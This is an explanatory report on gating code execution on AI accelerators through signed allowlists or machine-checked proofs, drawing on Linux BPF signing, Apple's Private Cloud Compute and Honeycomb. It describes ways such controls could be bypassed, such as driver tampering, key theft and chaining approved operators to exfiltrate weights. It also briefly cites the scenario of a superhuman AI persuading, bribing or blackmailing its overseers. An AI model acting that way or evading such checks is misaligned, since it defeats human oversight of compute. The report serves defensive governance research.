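# Signed Allowlists and Machine-Checked Proofs as Conditions for Running Code on AI Chips

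## What would it mean for an AI chip to refuse unapproved code?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the highly parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Whoever controls such a chip today can run almost any program on it. Some researchers and policy groups want the chip to test each program before running it and block any that fails.

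An AI chip could check code in two ways before running it. Under a signed allowlist, the chip runs only code with a valid digital signature from an approving authority, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or several parties acting together. Under a proof requirement, the chip runs any code that comes with a valid mathematical proof that it meets a published specification, regardless of who wrote or approved the code.

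Consumer electronics already use signed allowlists. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that hardware in Apple's iPhone blocks the installation of unauthorised applications, and that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the features such restrictions need. Proof requirements are much rarer, and the most detailed evidence about them comes from the Linux operating system.

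### What reaches an accelerator when a job starts

An accelerator cannot start a job alone. According to NVIDIA's programming guide *Programming Model*, an application usually begins on the computer's ordinary processor (the CPU), copies data into the accelerator's memory, starts code there and waits for the result. Several layers of software take part in this process.

The lowest layer of software is firmware, which runs on the accelerator's own small control processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how firmware starts on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU that the company has only partly documented. The computer sends several firmware images to a security processor on the GPU, which launches the firmware that manages the rest of the chip only after checking NVIDIA's signatures on the images. The images arrive through the driver, the software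 on the CPU that passes commands and data to the GPU. Part of the driver sits inside the operating system, and part belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs.

The user supplies GPU kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, and launch settings for each one. The term "GPU kernel" avoids confusion with the kernel of an operating system such as Linux, which is unrelated. The launch settings fix how many copies of the GPU kernel (threads) run in parallel and in what groups (blocks). Whether a program is safe can depend on these settings. Suppose that each thread writes one entry of a 1,000-entry table. A launch with 1,000 threads stays within the table, but with 1,024, the most that NVIDIA allows in one block, the last 24 threads write into memory beyond it unless the programmer has guarded against this.

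The last two parts are the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the data to process. To the hardware, both are just values in memory. The same matrix-multiplication kernel can serve a weather simulation, a customer-service chatbot or a model that a regulator has banned, so a chip that vets programs does not automatically vet models. GPU kernels, launch settings, model and data together make up the workload.

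Checks today mostly stop at the firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that devices with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, whereas anyone can easily modify or replace ordinary software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the chain of checks on the H100 begins with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU. Outsiders cannot easily inspect the code that passes these checks because GPU firmware remains closed-source as well as vendor-signed, which *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) criticizes.

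GPUs normally run users' kernels without any such check. In the sample code of NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API*, an application loads a package of GPU code by giving a file name, with no signature or certificate. The H100's confidential-computing mode encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter a customer's work, but it does not limit what that work may do. Customers' applications run in this mode unmodified, as Gu and colleagues note. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that confidential computing still needs research and development before regulators can use it to learn in detail what an accelerator is running.

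### The terms behind the two tests

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight in a hundred-gigabyte model file produces a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A public-key signature is a number that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute for a given hash, and that anybody can check with the matching public key. A chip that checks firmware signatures needs only the public key, so a person who extracted that key from the chip still could not sign anything.

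A specification is a precise, published statement of what permitted code must or must not do. An example is "The program never writes outside its 800-byte buffer," where a buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for some purpose.

A formal proof is a list of small steps that ends with the claim being proved. Each step follows from earlier steps or stated assumptions by a fixed rule. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. If the first takes up *s* bytes, the second starts at byte *s* and may fill at most 800 − *s* bytes, so it ends no later than *s* + (800 − *s*) = 800. A person can see this at a glance, but the machine-readable proof has 33 steps, 20 of which only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

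A proof checker is a program or circuit that tests whether each step of a supplied proof follows the rules. It does not search for proofs. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, gives the example of a rule that allows a step to conclude A, or to conclude B, from "A and B". The checker rejects the proof if that step concludes anything else.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the proof checker that Cai and colleagues built, it includes the compiler that turns the checker's source code into machine code, because a faulty compiler could introduce errors into a correctly designed checker.

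A signed allowlist lets code run only if a recognised authority has approved its exact bytes, while a proof requirement lets it run only if those bytes are proven to obey a given rule.

A signature therefore shows that an authority approved a file, but not what the file does. A developer who recompiles a signed program with a newer compiler will usually get different bytes and need a new signature, even if the program does the same thing as before. If the authority signs a harmful program by mistake, every chip that accepts its signatures will run it. A proof covers a program's behaviour rather than its history, but only the behaviour that the specification mentions, so a program proven to stay inside its buffer may still be training a forbidden model.

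### Proposals for AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest case for a proof requirement in *Provably safe systems*. They start from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. They trace the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis. A GPU that qualified as "provably compliant hardware" could not run code without such a proof. They compare this restriction to a law of physics, which nobody needs to enforce.

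They insist on proof because an AI far cleverer than its overseers might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a dangerous system, but it could not prove a falsehood. They also rely on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but is quick to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker for the Metamath proof language takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. An untrusted AI may therefore write both the code and the proof, so long as it does not write the proof checker. Humans, with AI assistance, keep control of the specification. Tegmark repeats this division of labour in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, under the name "vericoding".

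The plan's proponents acknowledge a serious drawback. They expect that powerful programs able to pass the test will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Other AI systems would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code. A chip that applied such a rule strictly would not run the language models now running in data centres.

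It is also unclear which rules a specification could express. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) considered a separate processor beside the AI chip that would enforce an agreed set of rules automatically. They doubted that a fully automatic version was feasible. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, which is not a technical property, and many safety properties of advanced AI cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a device to check them when someone is trying to deceive it. Their doubt deserves weight because one of the four co-authors, David Dalrymple, originally proposed the fully automatic version.

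Narrower rules look much more attainable. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a system that analyses GPU programs before they run and uses that analysis to decide whether to admit them, without needing to know who wrote them. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes an AI-agent system that establishes memory safety and thread safety for existing CUDA code, under explicit conditions about how other software calls it. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) pursues machine-checked proofs about programs in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language. People can now obtain proofs about real GPU kernels, but these proofs concern memory access, interference between threads and correct results, and fall short of showing that a workload is not a dangerous training run.

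Proposals for signatures build on mechanisms that already exist for firmware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would allow only authorised, signed code on the accelerators that handle a laboratory's most sensitive models. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) is mainly about chips that stop working without a valid licence, but it suggests that later licences might cover only particular model weights or approved workloads and require several independent bodies to agree. That would go further than the "offline licensing" in the CNAS paper, where a licence is used up as the chip computes, which limits how much the chip can compute but not what it can run.

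A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes checking models instead of programs. Its author is worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the monitoring that AI companies apply on their own servers. Under the proposal, a GPU would not load a model's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold its weights, without a certificate that the model complies with a safety standard. The scheme is modelled on web certificates, which show a visitor's browser that a recognised certificate authority has vouched for a site.

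The analogy to web certificates holds for the mechanics but not for deciding what to certify. A basic web certificate confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, which an authority can test automatically. The author acknowledges that there is no comparable test for whether a model is safe, and leaves open who would issue the certificates and on what basis. The post's fallback is to certify integrity, so that chips would run models as originally published but not altered versions. This is a signed allowlist of model files, and it is only as good as the safeguards the original developers put in. It would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless modified models, so the author would consider applying it only to models above some threshold of danger.

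The post proposes putting the check in the CUDA driver, on the grounds that the driver is closed-source and new GPUs need recent versions of it. This seems too weak. The driver runs on a CPU that the user may control. To study the H100, Gu and colleagues added their own tracing code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and loaded modified libraries to watch the closed parts. Someone determined to remove a safety check could try the same methods. A commenter under the post preferred to build the check into the chip, as Apple does.

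### BPF, where both ideas are in use

No widely used AI chip applies either condition to users' GPU kernels, so much of the practical evidence has to come from other systems. The best-documented case is BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter, whose extended version is called eBPF), which lets users load small programs into the running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as handling network traffic. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the design. A bad program there could compromise the whole machine, so every program must pass a verifier. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first examines the program's overall structure and then simulates every possible path through it.

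The standard verifier determines whether a program is safe without reading a supplied proof. Sun's patches, which went out for comment in November 2025, would let a user supply one where the verifier's own reasoning falls short, and Cai and colleagues have since built a replacement checker for the same proofs. Linux can also check signatures on BPF programs, but they are optional unless an administrator's policy requires them. According to *BPF signing* in the Linux kernel documentation, a valid signature establishes "*origin and integrity*, not safety", and a signed program must still pass the verifier.

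The evidence from BPF about signatures should carry over to accelerators fairly well, since the mathematics of a signature is the same for any file. The evidence about proofs carries over less well. BPF programs are small and run on a CPU, and the verifier mostly checks memory access and whether the program ends. A GPU kernel may run as thousands of threads at once, and a proof has to cover every order in which they might access shared memory.

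### Five points of comparison

The choice between the conditions depends on trust, flexibility, the risk of censorship, the size of the checker and resistance to key theft. With a signed allowlist, everyone affected has to trust the approving authority to judge code well and protect the signing key. A proof requirement moves that trust to the people who write the specification and to the proof checker. A signed allowlist also makes developers wait for a new approval whenever the bytes of their program change. Under a proof requirement they wait for a proof instead, and for some harmless programs nobody may be able to find one.

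Signed allowlists risk censorship because an authority can withhold its signature for any reason, without explanation. Under a proof requirement, anyone who wanted to ban something would have to write the ban into a public specification, though a majority might be willing to do that. Signature checks are short, standard code, whereas proof checkers range from a few hundred lines to several thousand, and a checker for accelerators would also need an accurate mathematical description of the chip. A thief who obtains the signing key can approve any program in the authority's name. A proof requirement has no such key for programs, but an attacker could bypass it by exploiting a soundness bug, a flaw that lets the proof checker accept a proof of something false.

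## How does a signed allowlist decide what may run?

Under a signed allowlist, people decide in advance which code to approve, and the chip then checks only whether the code it receives is code they approved. Their review may take weeks, but the chip's check takes a fraction of a second.

### From submission to signature

Approval begins when a developer submits code to the approving authority. Much of today's signed software comes from the company that signs it, so this step happens in private. A regulator would need a formal procedure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines one for the largest training runs. The developer would file a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities and plans for testing it, and independent assessors would respond. In time, regulators might have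 to approve each such run in advance, as they do for rocket launches.

Reviewers mostly read source code, the text that programmers write, while chips run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Someone who controls the build machine could add a back door that appears nowhere in the source. A reproducible build guards against this. The developer fixes the tools and settings so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. Several parties can then build the program separately and compare results before anyone signs it. Alden (2025) reports in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* that Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF in Linux, has argued that signing is pointless without a trusted build system.

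The authority then computes the hash of the finished file and signs the hash. The signed file can travel to the chip by any route, including an untrusted network or a memory stick, because changing a single bit would invalidate the signature. This suits data centres that operators have cut off from the internet for security.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose that a program *P* arrives with a version number *v* and a signature *σ*. The chip already holds the authority's public key *K*, a minimum version number *m*, a list *R* of revoked keys and a list *S* of the hashes of revoked programs. With *H* for the hash function, the rule is:

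run *P* only if Verify(*K*, *H*(*P*, *v*), *σ*) = true, and *v* ≥ *m*, and *K* ∉ *R*, and *H*(*P*, *v*) ∉ *S*

The first condition is the signature check. The chip has to compute the hash itself, since an attacker could attach the hash of an approved program to a different program. It also has to run the same copy it hashed, since otherwise the host computer could replace the program in memory between the check and the launch.

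The condition *v* ≥ *m* provides rollback protection. Suppose version 7 of a program has a flaw that lets users switch off a safeguard, and the authority fixes it in version 8. The signature on version 7 remains mathematically valid, so without this condition an attacker could reinstall that version. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that run firmware only if its version number is greater than a value in secure memory. This is the same rule if the stored value is the newest forbidden version, whereas *m* is the oldest permitted one. The authority's signature must cover the version number, or the attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9.

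One counter is enough for firmware, where each release replaces the last. A signed allowlist for users' GPU kernels might cover thousands of unrelated programs on different release schedules. The chip would need either a counter for each program or a single version number for the whole allowlist, with every program's hash in one signed file.

The last two conditions cover revocation. Revoking a key disables everything the authority signed with it, so the authority must sign the harmless programs again. Revoking a program's hash disables only that program. Antivirus software uses similar lists of known bad files, which malware authors evade by altering a few bytes. Altering a revoked program this way doesn't let it run, because the altered file has no valid signature.

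However, revocation works only if the update reaches the chip, and an owner who wants to keep running a revoked program has a strong incentive to block it. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. The chip stops working if it goes too long without a new licence, and each licence carries a minimum version number, so an owner who skips an update eventually loses the use of the chip. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but give operators more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering the licences through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction and so cannot leak anything out of a sealed data centre.

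Expiry also requires a trustworthy way to measure time, which could be a secure clock or a count of the chip's own processing cycles. With a cycle count, an operator could leave chips idle and save licensed time for later, which Petrie and Aarne would counter with usage reports.

### Approval by several parties

The rule so far assumes one key and one authority. Under threshold approval, at least *k* of *n* named parties must sign before an approval counts. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure for checking this, the device computes the hash and goes through the signatures one by one. It ignores any from parties not on its list, and it counts each party at most once so that no party can reach *k* by repeating its own signature. It accepts as soon as the count reaches *k*.

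Raising *k* makes careless approvals harder but also makes obstruction easier, because *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block a program. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, any three parties can approve a program, and any three can block it by refusing to sign. With *k* = 5, all five parties must sign before a bad program is approved, but any one of them can block any program.

Petrie and Aarne designed this procedure for updates to the rules that a device enforces, but it would work equally well for approving workloads. They would let the threshold vary, perhaps requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within an agreed range. They would also allow updates to the list of signers. The threshold for those updates is especially important because any group large enough to pass one could remove the other parties from the list.

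Anyone can prove that a party approved something by showing the party's signature, but Petrie and Aarne expect that proving a party has not approved something would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's key.

### What exactly does the authority sign?

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, so the authority has to know in advance which bytes will run. This turned out to be impossible with BPF programs.

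Linux and its loading software change a BPF program after the developer has built it. BPF programs keep their data in tables called maps, and their instructions include each map's identifying number, which Linux assigns at load time and which differs on every run. The programs also read the kernel's internal records, whose layout changes between kernel versions. A field that starts at byte 16 of a record on one machine might start at byte 24 on another, so the loading software corrects the program to match. According to Linux kernel documentation, there is therefore no fixed string of bytes that a developer could sign at build time and the kernel would then load.

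Linux 6.18 introduced KP Singh's workaround for this. The developer signs a small BPF program, called the loader, which does the rewriting on the target machine. The loader's instructions are the same on every kernel, so its signature stays valid. The real program travels with it as data. In 6.18, the signature covered only the loader, which contained a hash of the data. The kernel checked the signature and started the loader, and the loader then compared the data with the hash.

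Several Linux developers objected that the kernel consulted its security modules too early, after checking the loader's signature but before the loader had checked the data. Administrators can install these modules to block actions or record them for auditors. Paul Moore, who maintains the security-module framework, pointed out that a module could record a success and the load could then fail. Starovoitov saw no problem. He compared the loader to a self-extracting zip archive, where one signature covers the whole archive and nobody expects separate signatures on the extracted files. He rejected a rival patch set by Blaise Boscaccy in which the kernel checked loader and data together, and Alden judged in October 2025 that further attempts of this kind were unlikely to succeed.

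Less than a year later, Linux adopted much the same idea. A maintainer added the reworked design to BPF's development code on July 8, 2026, according to an automated notice on a kernel mailing list, *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026). The developers changed the 6.18 version because the kernel itself never confirmed that the data was what the developer had signed. They did not regard that version as broken, since a correct loader would still have caught altered data. The old design was also awkward to audit. According to *Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, one of the patches in the series, anyone who signed or reviewed a program had to disassemble the loader to confirm that it made the comparison.

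In the new design, the software that loads the program puts the data in a map that only this loader can use, and freezes the map so that other software cannot change it. The kernel joins the loader's instructions and the frozen data end to end and checks one signature over the whole. The loader runs only after this check, and then does the rewriting and installs the real program. The kernel gives the loader the same map it checked, so nobody can substitute another, and it refuses to connect a signed program to any map that the signature does not cover. Borkmann (2026) explains in *Documentation/bpf* that the check is complete before a security module makes its decision, and that the kernel never verifies the loader without also verifying its data. An auditor can repeat the check on another computer with ordinary signature tools.

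The kernel still never checks a signature on the final, rewritten program. It relies on the loader to turn approved data into the right program every time. Anyone copying the design would face two other limits. The kernel only records whether a program has a valid signature, and none of its ready-made security modules yet uses that record to block unsigned programs, so administrators have to write such a policy themselves. The loader and its data must also fit into about 16 mebibytes. A hundred-gigabyte model is roughly 6,000 times too large, so a chip that checked models this way would have to do it in pieces, for example against a signed list with one hash for each piece.

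### Code that the GPU's driver compiles on arrival

GPUs have the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often distribute CUDA programs in the PTX language because machine code for one generation of GPU may not run on the next. The driver compiles the PTX into machine code when the program loads. AI frameworks such as PyTorch can also generate new GPU kernels during a job, tuned to the sizes of the arrays in use. The machine code that runs may therefore depend on the GPU model, the driver version and the array sizes, so no authority could sign every possible version beforehand.

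The authority could sign only finished machine code, one version for each GPU model, and forbid compilation at run time. Apple took this approach for the ordinary code on its own AI servers. Or the authority could sign the PTX and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully. The compiler would then be part of the trusted computing base, but today it runs on a CPU that the user may control. By analogy with the BPF design, the compiler could move to a protected processor, where it would run only if signed and would accept only signed PTX. But a GPU compiler is far larger and more complex than a BPF loader, so this would require trusting much more code.

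Launch settings raise the same problem, because a signature on the GPU kernel alone does not determine how many threads will run it. The obvious remedy is to put the launch settings under the same signature as the code, as Linux now does with the loader's data.

### Operators, programs or whole jobs

The authority also has to choose how much to approve at once. The smallest useful unit is an operator, a piece of code for one standard operation such as multiplying two matrices. AI workloads use a fairly limited set of operators, so an authority could review a library of them once and let developers combine them freely, without signing each new model.

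Operators that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues for protecting the most sensitive AI systems against the best-resourced states. It warns that an attacker who has taken over the computer that sends work to an accelerator might arrange approved operations in a sequence that leaks secrets. For example, a library might have one operator that copies a block of memory, one that compresses numbers and one that writes results to an output buffer. Every AI job needs operations like these, but an attacker who can choose their order and inputs could use them to copy out a model's weights.

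The draft is written as additions to a standard US government catalogue of security controls. Its code authentication control requires accelerators in a "Weight Enclave", the isolated area for systems with direct access to the most sensitive models, to verify a signature on all code before running it. This explicitly includes firmware and the compiled operators that make up a workload. The organisation must also prevent a compromised computer from misusing approved workloads to extract confidential information, and must keep tamper-evident logs.

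Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent harmful sequences. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. Current commercial accelerators have no such mechanism, but Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, demonstrated one. In the second, the organisation permits only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one GPU kernel, after verifying that none of them can leak data either alone or together. The organisation then doesn't have to wait for chip makers to change their designs, but its own software becomes more complicated. Verification is also demanding, and signing the kernels does not make it easier.

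Under the draft, AI models would run research experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined environments where the strict rule about signed code does not apply. This exemption is sensible because experimental code changes constantly and signing every version would be hard to sustain. It also means the draft offers little evidence about how a signed allowlist would work for ordinary research.

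Signing a whole program fixes the order of its operations, which removes much of the danger from harmful sequences. The signature doesn't restrict which model and data the program will process.

Signing a whole job would cover these too. Petrie and Aarne describe something close to this, which they call static declaration. The developer describes the whole computation in advance, and the device checks the description against the rules and then confirms that the accelerator follows it. This would work for running a conventional neural network for a fixed number of steps. It would not work in the same way for a sparse mixture-of-experts model, because the data determines which parts of the network process each piece of input, so nobody can write down the exact sequence of operations beforehand. For such models, Petrie and Aarne propose checking operations as they happen, but an authority could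 not sign the sequence in advance and could at most sign the rules for choosing it.

Logging a large job would also take a lot of storage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator might run 10 GPU kernels a second, and that describing each kernel would take about a kilobyte. For 100,000 accelerators, the log would grow by a gigabyte every second. Training repeats the same steps many times, so a signed description could be much shorter than the log, but something would still have to compare the two.

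It is also unclear whether a chip could reliably identify the job it was running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some on-chip security features are already common. But it lists verifying a workload's code, and the location of its model and data, as an open research problem when someone may be trying to disguise them.

The case for signing whole jobs is strongest when jobs are few and large. Belfield's proposal for approving training runs relies on a 2024 assumption that only a handful of companies could carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. A human authority could review that many runs, but not every job that a cloud provider's customers submit in an afternoon.

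### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses a large signed allowlist for AI servers. Its paper *Private Cloud Compute* describes these servers, which handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built them to process personal data without its own staff being able to see it, and restricting which code can run is central to that design.

The first servers use Apple's own chips. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that specific machine. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list and prevents changes to it while the server runs. Programs cannot compile or inject new code, and Apple left out the remote-access tools that administrators normally use to repair servers.

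This alone would only show that Apple had approved the software, and users might want to check Apple itself. Apple therefore added a public log of the hashes of all the code that runs on the servers. Nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, a user's device asks for an attestation, a signed report from the server's hardware about the software it is running. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches an entry in the log can read it. If Apple secretly built a version that recorded users' conversations, it would have to put that version in the log, or users' devices would not send requests to servers running it.

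The log makes a bad approval easier to discover but does not prevent one. Apple writes, approves and signs the software, and no outsider has to agree. Researchers may have to wait to inspect the software, because Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever comes first. They mostly receive machine code, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts. An approving authority for AI chips could adopt the same kind of log, which would let developers and the public see everything it had approved but not what it had rejected.

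In June 2026 Apple extended the system to GPUs that it did not design. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google's data centres with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation and run in confidential-computing mode. Apple still approves all the software and promises to publish it. It also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a preview period that summer.

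This is the closest existing system to a signed allowlist for AI chips, but the check happens on users' devices instead of on the chips. Confidential computing does not restrict which GPU kernels may run on the Google servers, so Apple's devices withhold their data from any server whose software Apple has not approved. This protects users well, since a server without their data cannot expose it. It would do little against a chip owner who wanted to train a forbidden model, because that owner would already have the data and would not need any from users' devices. To stop that owner, the accelerator itself would have to block the code.

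Apple also pays outside researchers who find flaws in the software that runs on these servers. Apple has already signed all of this software, but a signed program can still contain a dangerous mistake. For the same reason, Linux kernel documentation describes a signature as establishing origin and integrity but not safety.

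## How does a proof requirement decide what may run?

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) worked out how an operating system could require a proof with every program that users load into its core. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on this method, called proof-carrying code.

### The method, applied to a buffer

A GPU kernel might fill a buffer of 1,048,576 bytes with copies of one 4-byte number, with each thread writing one copy. If the user launches 1,024 blocks of 256 threads, the 262,144 threads fill the buffer exactly.

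The host is the system that decides whether to run the code. For a proof requirement on AI chips, that would be the chip. The host first publishes a specification, which Necula and Lee call a safety policy. It includes a procedure for turning code into a formula, the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what will be true when the program starts.

For the fill program, the rule is that no thread may write outside the buffer. If the buffer starts at address *B*, the policy permits a 4-byte write at address *a* only if:

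*B* ≤ *a* and *a* + 4 ≤ *B* + 1,048,576

The precondition is that a buffer of that length really does start at *B*, and that the launch has 1,024 blocks of 256 threads.

The producer, who could be anyone, sends machine code and a proof. The host works out for itself what must be proved by deriving a formula from the machine code, starting at the last instruction and working backwards. At a write, it adds the condition that the program is allowed to write to that address. At an addition, it replaces the result with the sum that produced it, wherever the result appears in the conditions collected so far. At a branch, it keeps the conditions for both outcomes. When the host reaches the first instruction, the formula refers only to values that exist when the program starts.

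Necula and Lee did this for programs that run as a single sequence of instructions. For the fill program, the host can leave the block number *b* and the thread number *t* as unknowns, so that one formula covers every thread. Each thread computes its position as 256*b* + *t* and writes 4 bytes at *B* + 4(256*b* + *t*). The host therefore needs a proof that, for every *b* from 0 to 1,023 and every *t* from 0 to 255:

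*B* ≤ *B* + 4(256*b* + *t*) and *B* + 4(256*b* + *t*) + 4 ≤ *B* + 1,048,576

The first part holds because *b* and *t* are never negative. For the second part, the largest position is 256 × 1,023 + 255 = 262,143. That thread's write starts 4 × 262,143 = 1,048,572 bytes into the buffer and fills the last 4 bytes, so the obligation holds.

A machine-readable proof would need more steps, because numbers in a processor wrap around to zero when they grow too large. For example, Necula and Lee's rules let a proof simplify *x* + *y* − *y* to *x* only after establishing that *x* fits in a 64-bit register.

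The host checks that every step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof ends with the formula the host derived. It then runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

Now suppose the user launches the same program with 512 threads per block. The program reads the block size from the launch settings, so each position becomes 512*b* + *t*, and the largest is 512 × 1,023 + 511 = 524,287. The writes need 2,097,152 bytes, twice the length of the buffer, and every write from block 512 onwards lands outside it. The formula is false, so the proof fails and the chip rejects the launch.

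A signature over the program alone would not catch this, because the thread count is set at launch and changing it leaves the program's bytes unchanged.

The programmer could also fix the program by having each thread write only if its position is below 262,144. The formula would then need to hold only for those positions, and a proof would exist for any number of threads.

### Why the host needs no trusted third party

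The host derives the formula and checks the proof itself, so it does not matter who wrote the program or how it arrived. Necula and Lee consider how an attacker could tamper with the code or the proof in transit. Changing the code will almost certainly change the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. Changing the proof makes it invalid or turns it into a proof of something else. If an attacker changes both and the check still passes, the altered program obeys the policy and the host is safe, but the program could still do the wrong job for the user.

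The researchers compared the proof requirement with a trusted compiler that signs its output. They expected signatures to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce, but objected that a signature does not show that code is safe and that somebody has to manage the keys. Anyone who distrusts the host's proof checker can write another from the published rules. Their own checker took about five pages of C.

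### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four filters in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, which ruled out loops and guaranteed that the filter would finish.

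| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A theorem prover that its makers called a toy found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds once they had built enough arithmetic into it.

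Once their proofs were checked, the filters ran faster than any of the alternatives. The original Berkeley Packet Filter, the ancestor of today's BPF, was about ten times slower because it interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it went. The proven filters also ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which adds a check to each risky memory operation. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the recorded network's rate of roughly 1,000 packets a second, that takes about 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

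Proofs are harder to produce for AI workloads. A GPU kernel that multiplies matrices has loops, and a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. When Necula and Lee tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of a program, though none of theirs did. We therefore can't infer much from their timings about how long it would take to check a proof for a large GPU kernel. The division of labour would be the same, with the producer supplying the proof and the host checking it.

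### Honeycomb: checking real GPU programs before they run

Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb so that customers who do not trust each other could share a GPU without reading or corrupting each other's data. Before a GPU kernel may run, a validator on the CPU examines its machine code, so the compiler that produced the code does not have to be trusted.

The validator checks memory accesses much as in the buffer example. It expresses each address as a starting address plus a multiple of the block number and a multiple of the thread number, with extra terms for loops. The developer supplies preconditions, which limit the launch settings and the other values the GPU kernel receives. The validator uses these limits to calculate the lowest and highest possible addresses, and checks that they fall in a region where the program may make that kind of access. The Honeycomb paper's example is also a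 fill program, with 128 blocks of 256 threads.

A developer could supply false preconditions, so Honeycomb compares them with the real values at every launch. If the precondition is 256 threads per block, a launch with 512 fails the check. One family of matrix multiplications required 41 comparisons, which took about 0.04 microseconds. Honeycomb's other work on each launch request took about 8 microseconds.

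The validator performs static analysis by a fixed procedure. It is not a general proof system, because a developer who knows that a program is safe for some subtler reason has no way to submit an argument. For example, the validator cannot determine whether an access such as a[b[i]] is safe, where the program looks up a number in one table and uses it as a position in another. The developer then has to add a run-time check, an instruction that tests the address just before the access.

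Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on 23 applications, from scientific simulations to language models. Thirteen, including the language model BERT, needed no added checks, and the other ten needed between 1 and 44. NanoGPT, a program for training GPT models, has 7,202 memory instructions and needed 44 checks, which were in sorting routines that took up less than 0.02% of the running time. BERT ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb and NanoGPT ran no slower, because both spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the GPU kernels that do this passed unchanged. Results for the other applications varied more widely. The largest slowdown was 27%, for an image-processing program, though much of that came from a replacement driver that was slow at copying large files. Honeycomb validated each GPU kernel once, when the application loaded, which took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel.

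Honeycomb's trusted software has about 83,000 lines of code, about one-eighteenth of the roughly 1.5 million lines in Linux and its GPU driver. Part of that reduction comes from monitors that supervise the driver so that nobody has to trust it. A chip that only checked programs would not reduce the amount of trusted code as much.

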